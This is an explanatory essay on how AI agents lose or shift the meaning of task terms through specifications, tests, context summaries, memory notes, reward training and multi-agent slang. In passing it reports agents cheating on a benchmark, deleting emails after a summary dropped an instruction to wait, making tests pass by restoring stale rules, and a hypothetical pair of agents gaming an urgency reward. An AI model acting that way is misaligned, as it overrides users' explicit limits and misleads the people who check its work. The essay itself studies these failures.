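### Working from the specification

Some teams now practise specification-driven development, in which people write a detailed specification and agents generate the code from it. If the team makes every change in the specification first, old meanings should remain in fewer places. The programmer who fixed the dashboard would have had to change the specification's definition of "active user" to change the count.

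*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that projects with better specifications tended to have less complex code, but the correlation was weak (−0.21), and careful teams may simply write both better specifications and simpler code. In the interviews, one participant said their team had specified only the database, and the agents then copied its structure into the rest of the program. Another doubted that anyone would read everything the agents write, including generated specifications. A specification that nobody reads can keep an old meaning, just as a comment can.

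People who rely on the specification may also become less able to notice when the code doesn't match it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and others with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent completed the task more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. If the same happens with professional developers, a developer may know how the specification defines "active user" but not what the program counts.

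### Requirements that change midway

When a requirement changes during a task, an agent has to stop applying the old one without undoing work that is still valid. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved agents' state partway through a programming task and continued from there, either with nothing changed or with a change to something relevant, such as the goal, a colleague's code or the available tools. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Part of the difference comes from stricter scoring, since a changed continuation also had to pass checks on how the agent had adapted.

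In five systems, Huang and colleagues first added a notice of the change, then added a refreshed view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. With all three steps, the share of cases in which an agent succeeded in both continuations rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five systems. Earlier statements may therefore keep influencing an agent after they stop being true, though the experiment did not test removal without the other two steps.

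Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, found that agents can do better when requirements arrive gradually. Twelve models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received the full specification at the start and 51.6% when they received it in stages. When they also received reports of failures, they completed 64.1%. However, each stage in these tasks added requirements without replacing any, so no word had to change its meaning.

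*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several conversations that all ended with the same valid requirements. One stated them directly, another began with an old rule and then explicitly replaced it, and others repeated, split or withdrew parts. The agents saw the whole conversation before starting work. They succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 81.1% with the replacement.

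Wu and colleagues instead emphasise that in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of four equivalent conversations. Ordinary randomness might explain much of this. An agent that fails one attempt in ten by chance will fail at least one of four further attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Plain repetition also led to more of these failures than replacement did.

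With only five tasks, the study can't rule out a small effect, and in one run the agent did keep the replaced behaviour. Still, the agents seem to have coped fairly well when someone had clearly stated the replacement and the statement was still visible to them. In the "active user" example, the programmer who changed the dashboard never wrote such a statement.

### What a test can fix

Executable tests largely solve the problem for the cases they contain, since a test leaves no doubt about what the program should do in a given case. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the original tests exposed 17 of the 20 rewrites by Codex CLI. Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them, so the agent could not have hidden a failure by editing a test.

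But a test covers only the cases someone thought to include. The two accounts in the "active user" test fit both definitions, "logged in" and "opened the product", so the test passed before and after the meaning changed. An account that opened the product yesterday but last logged in 40 days ago would have exposed the difference. The programmer had no reason to test such an account in the first release, when people had to log in every time they opened the product.

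A test can also preserve a meaning that people have given up. Suppose the programmers update the dashboard to meet the new requirement, so that it counts only people who have edited a document. The function now correctly leaves out the test account, which logged in 10 days ago but has edited nothing, and the test fails. An agent that has to make all the tests pass might restore the old rule. The failure shows that the code and the test don't match, but only someone who knows about the finance team's decision can tell which is out of date.

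Old tests may also pass when they should not. In one case Huang and colleagues describe, a coworker added a new interface to a program while the agent was working on it. The agent first used the interface, then removed it. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the interface and did not cover it.

Turning words into a test can change what they cover. Ghimire and Damian converted each of the 184 rules into an automatic check, and the checks marked 51 rules as already broken on the day they were written. On review, Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 33 of these. In most of the other 18, the check did not match what the rule meant, for instance because the project listed exceptions elsewhere. They also reviewed 40 rules that had passed and found that the checks had missed violations of 5.

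Finally, somebody has to make sure the tests ran. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the stale test command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agent had passed the output through another program that shortened it, and that program reported success.

Like the 100 January tickets, a set of tests consists of fixed cases with recorded verdicts. Running them again can show that the code has changed, but not that people's standards have. If everyone in the company gradually comes to think of an active user as someone who pays, the code will not change and every test will still pass.

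## How summaries and stored notes change a term for an agent

In a long job, a model keeps rewriting the agent's record of the work. This makes the record less stable than an outdated code comment, which stays the same until somebody edits it. The rewriting can change a term's definition even if the person still uses the term the same way.

### What happens when the record fills up

When the agent's working record nears a limit, often 90% to 95% of the context window, the software that runs the agent starts compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents do this in roughly the same way. The software asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the record, and starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue.

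Once a summary replaces the earlier conversation, it is the agent's only account of that work, apart from any files it can reopen. If the summary defines "urgent", the agent goes by that definition. The next summary is based on the first one and the work since, so anything the first left out stays lost unless the person repeats it or a file contains it. Some software carries the opening instruction over word for word, but a definition the person gives partway through usually carries over only if the summary includes it.

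### How a note loses its exception

Suppose the person told the agent in January that a ticket is urgent if customers can't use something they pay for, unless they have a workaround. One customer can't export reports as PDFs but can export them as Word documents.

| Stage | Definition in the agent's context | Verdict on the PDF ticket |
|---|---|---|
| January | Urgent if the customer can't use a paid feature, unless the customer has a workaround | Not urgent |
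| After the first summary | Urgent: paid feature not working, no workaround | Not urgent |
| After the second | Urgent: paid feature not working (check for workarounds) | Usually not urgent |
| After the third | Urgent: paid feature not working | Urgent |

Each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before. The second summary turned a condition into advice, and the third dropped the advice, perhaps because no recent ticket had involved a workaround. If 8 of the old 100 tickets came from customers with a workaround, the agent would now mark 28 of the 100 urgent instead of 20, though nobody decided on the change.

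The person remembers the exception and has no reason to think the agent has lost it. Their screen may still show the January message, since compaction changes what the model receives but not necessarily what the person sees. Even if they read the latest summary, "paid feature not working" might look right because they would fill in the exception from memory. The only sign of the change is the extra urgent tickets, which the person could mistake for caution by the agent.

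Language models tend to drop qualifications when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared how models and human experts summarised 100 medical articles. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion, though the models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025.

Agents' stored notes have similar faults. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that language models had written about earlier conversations. Between 17% and 21% of the notes went beyond what the conversations supported, for example by leaving out a qualification or recording a plan as if it had happened. A note can also become stricter. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an imagined user whose mild preference is stated more strongly each time a model rewrites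 the note.

### Open questions recorded as settled

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single summary harms an agent's performance. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. For each task, they took one successful run, cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had twelve models each summarise the record up to that point. The agent then continued from each summary, with everything else restored to the same state. It could take no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point.

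Longer summaries would have had an advantage, so the researchers set a target length of 10% of the record's characters. They asked each model to trim or extend its summary, up to 30 times, until it was within 3% of that target. About 87% of the summaries met this requirement. The original task instruction stayed in the context word for word and didn't count towards the 10%.

The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The drop from 100% probably overstates the damage done by the summaries. The agent ran out of actions in more than nine out of ten failures, and even with the full record it might sometimes need more actions than one successful run did.

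As compaction came later, the agent did worse at web searches (from 53% to 35%) and better at software repairs (from 64% to 86%). Much of the progress in a repair is in the program's files, which the agent can reopen, but search results exist only in the record. A definition that someone gave in conversation also exists only there.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Sol list what the agent needed from each record, about 28 items per task, and look for these items in the summaries. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted nearly 6%. Distortion often accompanied failure. When the agent failed without using up its actions, typically by giving a wrong answer, 57% of the summaries had presented an open question as settled, compared with 46% when it ran out of actions. An important fact was missing in about 48% of both kinds of failure. These figures cover only failures,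 so they don't show how much more common the errors were in failed runs than in successful ones.

In one task, the agent had to find a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, the agent's search found Emmanuel College, which fits the dates but has a Hebrew name. In the successful run, the agent kept looking and found Veritas College. One model's summary instead listed Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent gave the wrong answer two actions later.

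All twelve summaries also described the school's town as a gold-rush town, though the question mentions no gold rush. The agent had added the phrase to its searches as a guess, and the summaries presented it as part of the task. "Urgent" could gain a criterion in the same way. If an agent happened to look at login problems first for a few weeks, a summary might record that urgent tickets are about logins.

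### Rules that vanish while the work goes on

In Salle and colleagues' experiments, changing how often compaction happened made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, but their summaries lost rules. One benchmark asks an agent to rebuild a program under three rules, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain why they started.

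The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had set 269 requirements. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Unless the customer has a workaround" is closer to the last kind. A coding agent can often tell from the files what it was building, but the files seldom show what the user told it not to do.

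In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does after losing an instruction to wait. A user asked it to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those.

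In a larger set of tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models were small, and many of the records were unrelated conversations joined together, so the 81% from real sessions is probably a better guide to a support team's experience. The 81% also includes requirements about what to build, which summaries rarely lose.

### Twelve summaries in a row

Suppose the software summarises the agent's record once a week for twelve weeks, and each summary has a 0.97 probability of leaving the definition of "urgent" intact. If the summaries are independent and a lost definition never returns, the definition survives all twelve with probability 0.97¹² ≈ 0.69, so the chance of losing it is nearly one in three. After 23 summaries, the definition is more likely to be lost than intact.

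Some tests suggest that 0.97 is too high. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints in a long conversation and summarised it three times, with more work in between. Only 46% of the constraints were still correct, or about 0.77 per summary. At that rate, about 4% would survive twelve summaries. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 36.8% of facts survived three rounds. The best method in *TRUSTMEM* (2026) did much better, making a major omission in 8% of updates. Since one update can contain many facts, the risk to any single definition would be smaller.

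Losses from one summary to the next may not be independent, however. A definition that survives the first summary may be in a form that later ones tend to copy, such as a line under the heading "Definitions". Some models also keep definitions more reliably than others, and a definition that a more reliable model has kept once is likely to survive again. The rules in the program-rebuilding benchmark fit this pattern. About 69% of them survived the first summary. Independent losses at that rate would leave less than 3% by the tenth, but 36% remained. The comparison is rough because not every run reached a tenth summary.

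Losing part of a definition can make further losses more likely. Once "no workaround" has become "check for workarounds", the condition is easier to drop. Without it, the agent marks tickets like the PDF one urgent, and its record then includes these verdicts as examples of what "urgent" means. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in repeated summaries will grow faster than the number of summaries for this kind of reason, while systems that can go back to the original record should stay steady. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) offers some support. GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without notes but began to fail on them when it used notes that a model had repeatedly rewritten. The order and grouping of the updates also changed the notes, which would not happen if each definition faced the same independent risk at each update.

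### Files that pass through many edits

An agent can also keep definitions in a file that it updates as it works. Compaction doesn't affect the file, but any edit may change something the model should have left alone. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied this at Microsoft with 19 models and 52 kinds of document, from recipes to accounts.

The researchers paired each editing instruction with one that reverses it. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write out a correct answer. They ran ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, each in a new session. Their scores compare content, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g counts as an error, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not.

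The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage across models came from a few edits that went badly wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. In a file of definitions, these errors are worse than deletions because a person can notice a missing entry more easily than a changed one.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test of whether content survives repeated edits with little human checking. The scores don't measure whether a model completed its task, whether a user would be satisfied or how capable the model is overall. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of the content, but the loss was under 1% for Python code. The study tried only a simple set of tools, and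 the researchers expect systems with better tools and checks to do better.

Most of these edits also reorganised a whole document, which is much harder than adding a line to a page of notes. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a definition would change, but the tendency of strong models to alter content and leave it in place probably applies to notes too.

### Definitions that stay in view

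A definition can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight and only later mentions that some of the snowballs melt.

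Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was spread over a conversation than when the model received it all at once. Giving all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so most of the loss came from spreading them out. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the difference between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. They often answered before they had all the information, then built on those early answers. When the user repeated everything at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it reached with the full instruction. Similarly, if the person explains "urgent" on Monday and adds the exception on Thursday, the agent may keep using Monday's explanation.

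These models are now old, and later work suggests that the problem can shrink. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on this kind of conversation and raised its score from 45% to 72%. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which used a different test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the judge did not see evidence from earlier requests. Neither paper repeated the 2025 experiment on the strongest current models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original drop came from a mismatch between what users meant and what models understood, not from a lack of ability.

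Agents can also give old definitions too much weight. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes treat something a user has withdrawn as still in force because it appears in the conversation. By contrast, the coding agents in *SpecPath* mostly coped with an explicit replacement.

### Missing, ignored or altered

If the agent marks the PDF ticket urgent, its context could be in any of three states.

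| Definition in the context | What the agent has to go on | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A list of open tickets, but no definition of "urgent" | It falls back on the model's usual meaning |
| Present but ignored | The full definition, including the exception | It follows the definition on some tickets but not on others |
| Present but altered | A definition without the exception | It applies the wrong definition consistently |

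Repeating a definition helps most when it is missing from the agent's context. In the email experiment, when the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13, the agent had the instruction but did not follow it. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task to deleting unwanted emails. When a summary changes the goal in this way, a repeated instruction conflicts with the new goal.

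An altered definition is the hardest to detect from the notes alone. Searching them for "urgent" would reveal a missing definition, but an altered one would look normal. Having a model check each note against the record before storing it may not help much, because the models in Liu and Zhao's tests accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported notes.

### Longer windows and outside notes

A longer context window reduces the number of summaries, but each one has more to cover. When Salle and colleagues started compaction at 160,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At 380,000 tokens, they needed no more than two. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, summaries kept about 90% of instructions when the record was 10,000 tokens long and a smaller share as it grew to 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length.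 Each summary may therefore lose more when there are fewer of them, and a record covering months of work would probably outgrow even a window of a million tokens.

A longer context window also retains mistakes for longer. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing an old Pokémon game. It spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard, although only a later version of the game requires the tea. If an agent has wrongly marked a few tickets urgent, a longer window gives those labels more time to influence later ones.

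Notes kept outside the conversation can preserve more of the user's constraints. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts these constraints from the record and attaches them to every summary. It kept over 90% of them, and the models then complied in 93% to 96% of tests. Salle and colleagues instead saved the whole record to a file that the agent could consult. The agent's scores did not improve, though they didn't measure whether it kept to the rules. An agent also needs a reason to open the file, and one whose definition of a term has lost an exception is unlikely to look for it. *Facts as First Class Objects* found that models which had lost a constraint went ahead with default choices and reported no uncertainty.

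It therefore seems safer for the software to put the definition into every new context, in the person's own words and with a decided case such as the PDF ticket. A summary can't shorten that note, but it can still add to the definition. In the school search, the summaries added a gold rush to the question even though the full question was there. The note will also keep January's meaning after the person's meaning has changed, unless somebody updates it.

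## How training and group work move agents' language away from human usage

Training changes the model rather than the text it reads. When training rewards agents only for success at a task, their language can move away from human usage, which researchers call language drift. Agents that mostly write to one another can also develop their own expressions without further training. Almost all of this evidence comes from agents working without a person, so it applies only indirectly to a person and an agent sorting tickets together.

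### Signals that only have to work

In research on emergent communication, agents start without a language and develop one by playing a game. A speaker is told which of two pictures is the target and sends a string of symbols to a listener, who picks a picture. If the listener picks the target, both receive a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely. At first the symbols mean nothing. But suppose the speaker happens to send symbol 47 for a picture of a bear and the listener happens to pick correctly. Both become slightly more likely to do the same again, and after many rounds symbol 47 reliably goes with bears. The word "bear" would have earned the same reward, so training doesn't favour it over symbol 47.

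Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, ran this game with cartoon scenes of two children. On the harder pairs of pictures, a speaker and a listener that had learned together from scratch succeeded 98% of the time. When people took the listener's place, the success rate was 50%, no better than guessing.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) showed experimentally that agents may not keep using English even if they already know it.

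### "Punk" for "child"

Lee and colleagues linked two translation programs. The first translated French picture captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together on captions, rewarding the first program according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German, without scoring the English itself.

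The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation. The German improved from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The English version left out the man and ended with the word "table" six times in a row, but the German version included him.

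Most of the improvement required no drift. When the researchers kept the first program fixed and trained only the second, the German score still rose to 22.4, about three quarters of the full gain.

One of the trained programs wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". None of the training text connected the two words, so the programs must have acquired this meaning while training together. When the first program wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", the second produced a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock.

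This resembles joint drift, since only someone reading the English would get the wrong idea.

### Three types of language drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which agents' messages can depart from human language.

| Type | What goes wrong | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural drift | The message is no longer fluent, grammatical English | How probable a general language model finds the message | "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times |
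| Semantic drift | The message, read literally, no longer fits the picture | How probable a captioning model finds the message for that picture, or how many words it shares with human captions | "tree" for the ground |
| Pragmatic drift | A person interprets the message differently from the listener agent | The listener agent's success rate minus people's | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both pictures |

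Their semantic drift is a difference between a message and ordinary English at one moment, not a change in one party's verdicts between two times. An agent that has narrowed "urgent" from 20 tickets to 16 might show neither of the first two types, because its messages would be good English and all 16 tickets would be urgent in the ordinary sense. Pragmatic drift is the closest match, because the words look normal and the problem lies in how different readers interpret them.

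In the hat example, people could only guess which picture the sentence described, but the listener agent picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had come to mean something more specific to the two agents, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. They compare this to a conceptual pact. But the agents reached theirs through changes to their weights, without proposing or accepting a name as the partners in the tangram game did.

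The researchers tested whether pragmatic drift can occur alone by having a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They then varied how much of each agent could learn from the reward. When the speaker learned only which caption to choose, the listener agent succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When the parts of both agents that process pictures could also learn, the listener agent's success rate rose to 96% and the human listeners' rate fell to 88%.

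The difference between agent and human success went from −4 to +8 percentage points. Of that 12-point change, 8 points came from the listener agent improving and only 4 from people getting worse, and people still understood most of the messages. The difference can also be positive because an agent is better at the game than people are, even if its messages have no private meaning, so Lazaridou and colleagues treat the difference as a rough indicator.

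### Keeping agents close to English

Researchers have tried several ways to stop this drift during training. Lee and colleagues first added a term to the reward for plausible English:

reward = log *p*(correct German | message) + *β* log *p*(message)

The first probability comes from the second translation program. The second probability, weighted by *β*, comes from a language model trained on ordinary English text. With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, the English score recovered from 12.4 to 21.6. But plausible English can still have the wrong meaning. In the researchers' example, agents under this constraint alone could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

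They therefore added a third term that measured how well a separate program could match the message to the picture the caption described. This is called grounding, because it ties the words to something outside the conversation. With both terms, the English score rose to 23.7, or to 26.2 when the language model had learned from picture captions, close to the original 27.2. The researchers found no more substitutions like "punk". The German score also rose to about 28, so keeping the English readable did not make the programs worse at their task.

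Lazaridou and colleagues tested a penalty for moving away from the original model. At each word, they measured how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the original model's and subtracted this from the reward. They also tested a version that kept the original model unchanged. That model wrote 20 candidate sentences, and training affected only which one the speaker sent. All the results below are for the harder pairs of pictures.

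| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| From human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| From captions, then from reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
| From captions, then from reward for choosing among candidates | 83% | 86% |

The penalty recovered 7 of the 16 points lost to reward training, so people still understood this speaker less well than one that had never trained on the task. Choosing among candidates was the only one of these methods that made the speaker more useful to people.

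A penalty based on the probability of words can't detect a private meaning for "Mike has a hat", because the sentence is ordinary English. A listener that doesn't learn is a better safeguard, since it can't adapt to the speaker. Training with such a listener raised the score of the speaker with the penalty from 69% to 75% when it was paired with people.

Lu and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2020, called seeded iterated learning. They copy an agent that already knows English, train the copy on the task for a while, and then train the original to imitate the copy's messages. They then copy the updated original and repeat the cycle. In the same French-to-German relay, the method produced less drift and better German than ordinary reward training. It doesn't require a separate language model or pictures.

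### Harder wording in current models

The agents in these experiments were small networks, and current language models start with far more knowledge of English. But developers train these models with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and those rewards need not depend on whether a person can follow what the model writes.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied nine leading models and five small ones. Each leading model held ten chats and five coding sessions, mostly of about 12 turns, with another model playing the user. The models also wrote essays. The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading, such as word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection, strings of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and things given verbs that normally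 need a living subject (a conversation "eats its own tail").

All nine leading models used more of these odd subjects than people did, and they also used rarer word sequences. The researchers compared the rarity of word sequences with people's only in the essays, because they had used the human chat and coding texts as the reference collections.

Clark and colleagues also translated each model's sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the hard features then became rarer in the chats and coding sessions. Some of this drop is expected, because translation software tends to choose common wording whoever wrote the original. For rare sequences, however, the drop was small or absent in the Llama models and the basic version of the Olmo model. It was larger in Olmo after training to follow instructions, and larger still in a version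 trained to reason. This suggests that the later stages of training are one source of these rare sequences.

An agent's wording can become hard to read without its terms changing meaning. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 reported that every test was "verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so this presumably meant that the new tests had failed on the old code. "Red" still covers the same tests. An agent could likewise describe tickets in long strings of nouns and still mark the same 20 urgent as before. The meaning of "urgent" could also drift while the writing stayed clear, for example if the agent marked only 16. Hard wording could make drift harder to notice if people start skimming the agent's messages, but Clark and colleagues did not test this or measure how well anyone understood the text.

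Models have not become steadily harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap.

### What a length penalty does

Clark and colleagues suspect that models write densely because their training rewards correct answers while the space for text is limited. To test whether such pressure can change a model's grammar, they trained a small Qwen2.5 model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each sentence had two correct forms, and in most cases one was shorter, for example because it left out "that". They reduced the reward for longer answers.

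Even a small length penalty made the model drop an optional "that" more than 98% of the time when there was no penalty for drifting from the original model. People tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. The model also began to drop "that" in phrases such as "sure that", which had not appeared in training. The shift was more gradual with the drift penalty. Of four unrelated constructions, only one showed the preference for shorter forms, and only without the drift penalty.

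So a length penalty can make a model's language less humanlike, at least in a small model with a simple task. The experiment does not show that length penalties explain how the leading models write, since the researchers had no access to those models' training. Dropping "that" also does not change what a sentence means.

The researchers also wonder whether long exchanges encourage compression, because several of the hard features were less pronounced in the essays, which the models wrote in one turn. But essays differ from chats and coding sessions in many other ways, and a 12-turn session is short compared with a project lasting months.

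### Slang in simulated towns

Agents can develop shared expressions without being trained to. Quadir's *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* reports on research in which groups of language models settled on common conventions just by interacting. The company Emergence has observed something similar in a much less controlled setting, the simulated towns described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Agents in these towns have more than 120 tools and receive live weather and news, and one town can include agents built on different companies' models.

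In September 2026, Emergence reported on the language of eight such groups. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes two of the expressions the agents invented. In one town, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, "the ledger remembers" was a warning that others would hold an agent's earlier behaviour against it. Each expression started with a single agent and spread to the rest, who soon stopped explaining what it meant. Nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

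Some of the slang is readable once you know the terms. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent on "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". If "cold hands" had the same meaning here, the paper went through three independent reviews and improved after each.

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that people could not understand up to half of the messages. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, specifies that this figure applies to some of the towns. According to that article's headline, the agents also invented the language to keep people out. Baronchelli rejects this reading because Emergence did not show that the agents had created a whole new language or were deliberately hiding anything. Some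 of the difficult messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others contained technical jargon with no clear referent, so the figure of one half does not measure how often meanings had changed. Emergence also ran each town only once, so we don't know how reliably such slang appears.

An outsider who sees a new phrase such as "cold hands" can tell that it needs explaining. "The ledger remembers" is riskier, because an outsider could take it literally and think they had understood. A task term whose meaning has drifted would be even harder to spot, because it was already in use before its meaning changed.

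Downes notes that the agents developed less slang in towns that mixed different models. This fits the reference games, where GPT-5.2 did better with copies of itself than with other companies' models. A person in the group might limit slang in the same way, but the towns contained only agents.

### When shorter messages pay

Conversations between models do not automatically become more compressed as they go on. The GPT-5 agents in Wang and colleagues' reference games hardly shortened theirs, but they had no strong reason to be brief. The agents in *GlossoGen* (2026) had such a reason, because they had a limited budget for messages. They handled a simulated emergency in which each had different information, and in some versions they could discuss afterwards what had gone wrong.

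When they had both the budget and the later discussion, the stronger models developed new, non-English languages. These languages had rules for forming new expressions, and newly added agents could learn to use the languages. Even some models too weak to create such a language could learn an existing one. The researchers attribute the languages to these conditions and to the models' abilities, so further training was apparently unnecessary.

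A support team is unlikely to limit its agent's messages so severely. But when several agents work on one queue, they may pass short notes to one another that the person never reads. The agents could then develop their own abbreviations, such as "u2" for "urgent, but can wait until tomorrow", and a later summary might translate "u2" as just "urgent".

### Word meanings on Moltbook

Even after weeks of posting to one another, agents may use words less consistently over time than people do in human communities. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the first eight weeks of Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, with Reddit and PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. For each week (or month, on PTT), they computed an embedding for each word from the words that appeared around it, then measured how far the embeddings moved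 from one period to the next. The average movement was 0.226 on Moltbook, 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on PTT.

Movement was also more predictable on the human forums, where the size of a word's movement in one period correlated with its movement in the next, at an average of 0.31 on Reddit and 0.62 on PTT. On Moltbook the correlation was 0.17, and shuffling the weeks gave similar values. "Crustafarian", for example, first meant a follower of a religion that agents had founded on the platform. More than 521 agents adopted the word, but the words around it shifted from the religion's own vocabulary to terms such as "scripture" and "taoism". Lin and colleagues conclude that a word can spread widely among agents without its meaning becoming settled.

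The researchers suggest that people remember how others have used a word, while conversations on Moltbook don't change its agents' weights. This is plausible, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Like other embedding measures, this one can register a change of topic as a change of meaning. When the researchers shuffled text between periods, Moltbook's words still appeared to move more than usual, so part of the measured movement is random variation. On Chirper, an older platform for AI agents, the movement was only 0.135, not much above Reddit's.

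Moltbook was also new, while the two human forums had existed for years. To check whether this mattered, Lin and colleagues looked at the first eight weeks of a new Reddit forum about programming with AI. Its words moved by 0.461, twice as much as Moltbook's. The researchers reasonably excluded this figure because the forum had grown from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth, which inflates the measure. They therefore have no usable figure for how far words move on a young human forum. The new forum's correlation between periods was 0.08, lower than Moltbook's, although it did depend on the true order of the weeks.

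### What carries over to a project with one agent

Most agents aren't trained on the projects they work on, so the person's corrections don't change their weights. The process that turned "child" into "punk" therefore can't operate while the person and the agent sort tickets, and we can't use the effect sizes from those experiments to estimate how many tickets would switch categories in six months.

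Training outside the project can still affect how an agent uses "urgent". Habits learned in training may lead the agent to use the word differently from people from the start. The provider may also replace the model halfway through the project. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ measurably in their wording, so they could also differ in which tickets they call urgent, though the study of wording did not test that.

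The experiments apply most directly if the company trains its own agents. Suppose one agent labels tickets and another assigns staff to them, and the company trains both by rewarding them for each urgent ticket answered within an hour. The first agent might learn to label tickets urgent when the second can get them answered quickly. Both would earn more reward while customers with difficult problems waited. People at the company would still take "urgent" to mean that a customer could not work. Scoring the labels against judgments from people outside the training would limit this drift, as the fixed listener did in the picture game.

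The findings from agent communities are harder to apply to long projects. Lin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to agents with persistent memory, and most agents on long projects have such memory in the form of stored notes. These notes could keep a term's meaning stable or preserve a changed one. The slang in Emergence's towns is more relevant when several agents share a project, because they can pick up expressions from one another's messages without any change to their weights.

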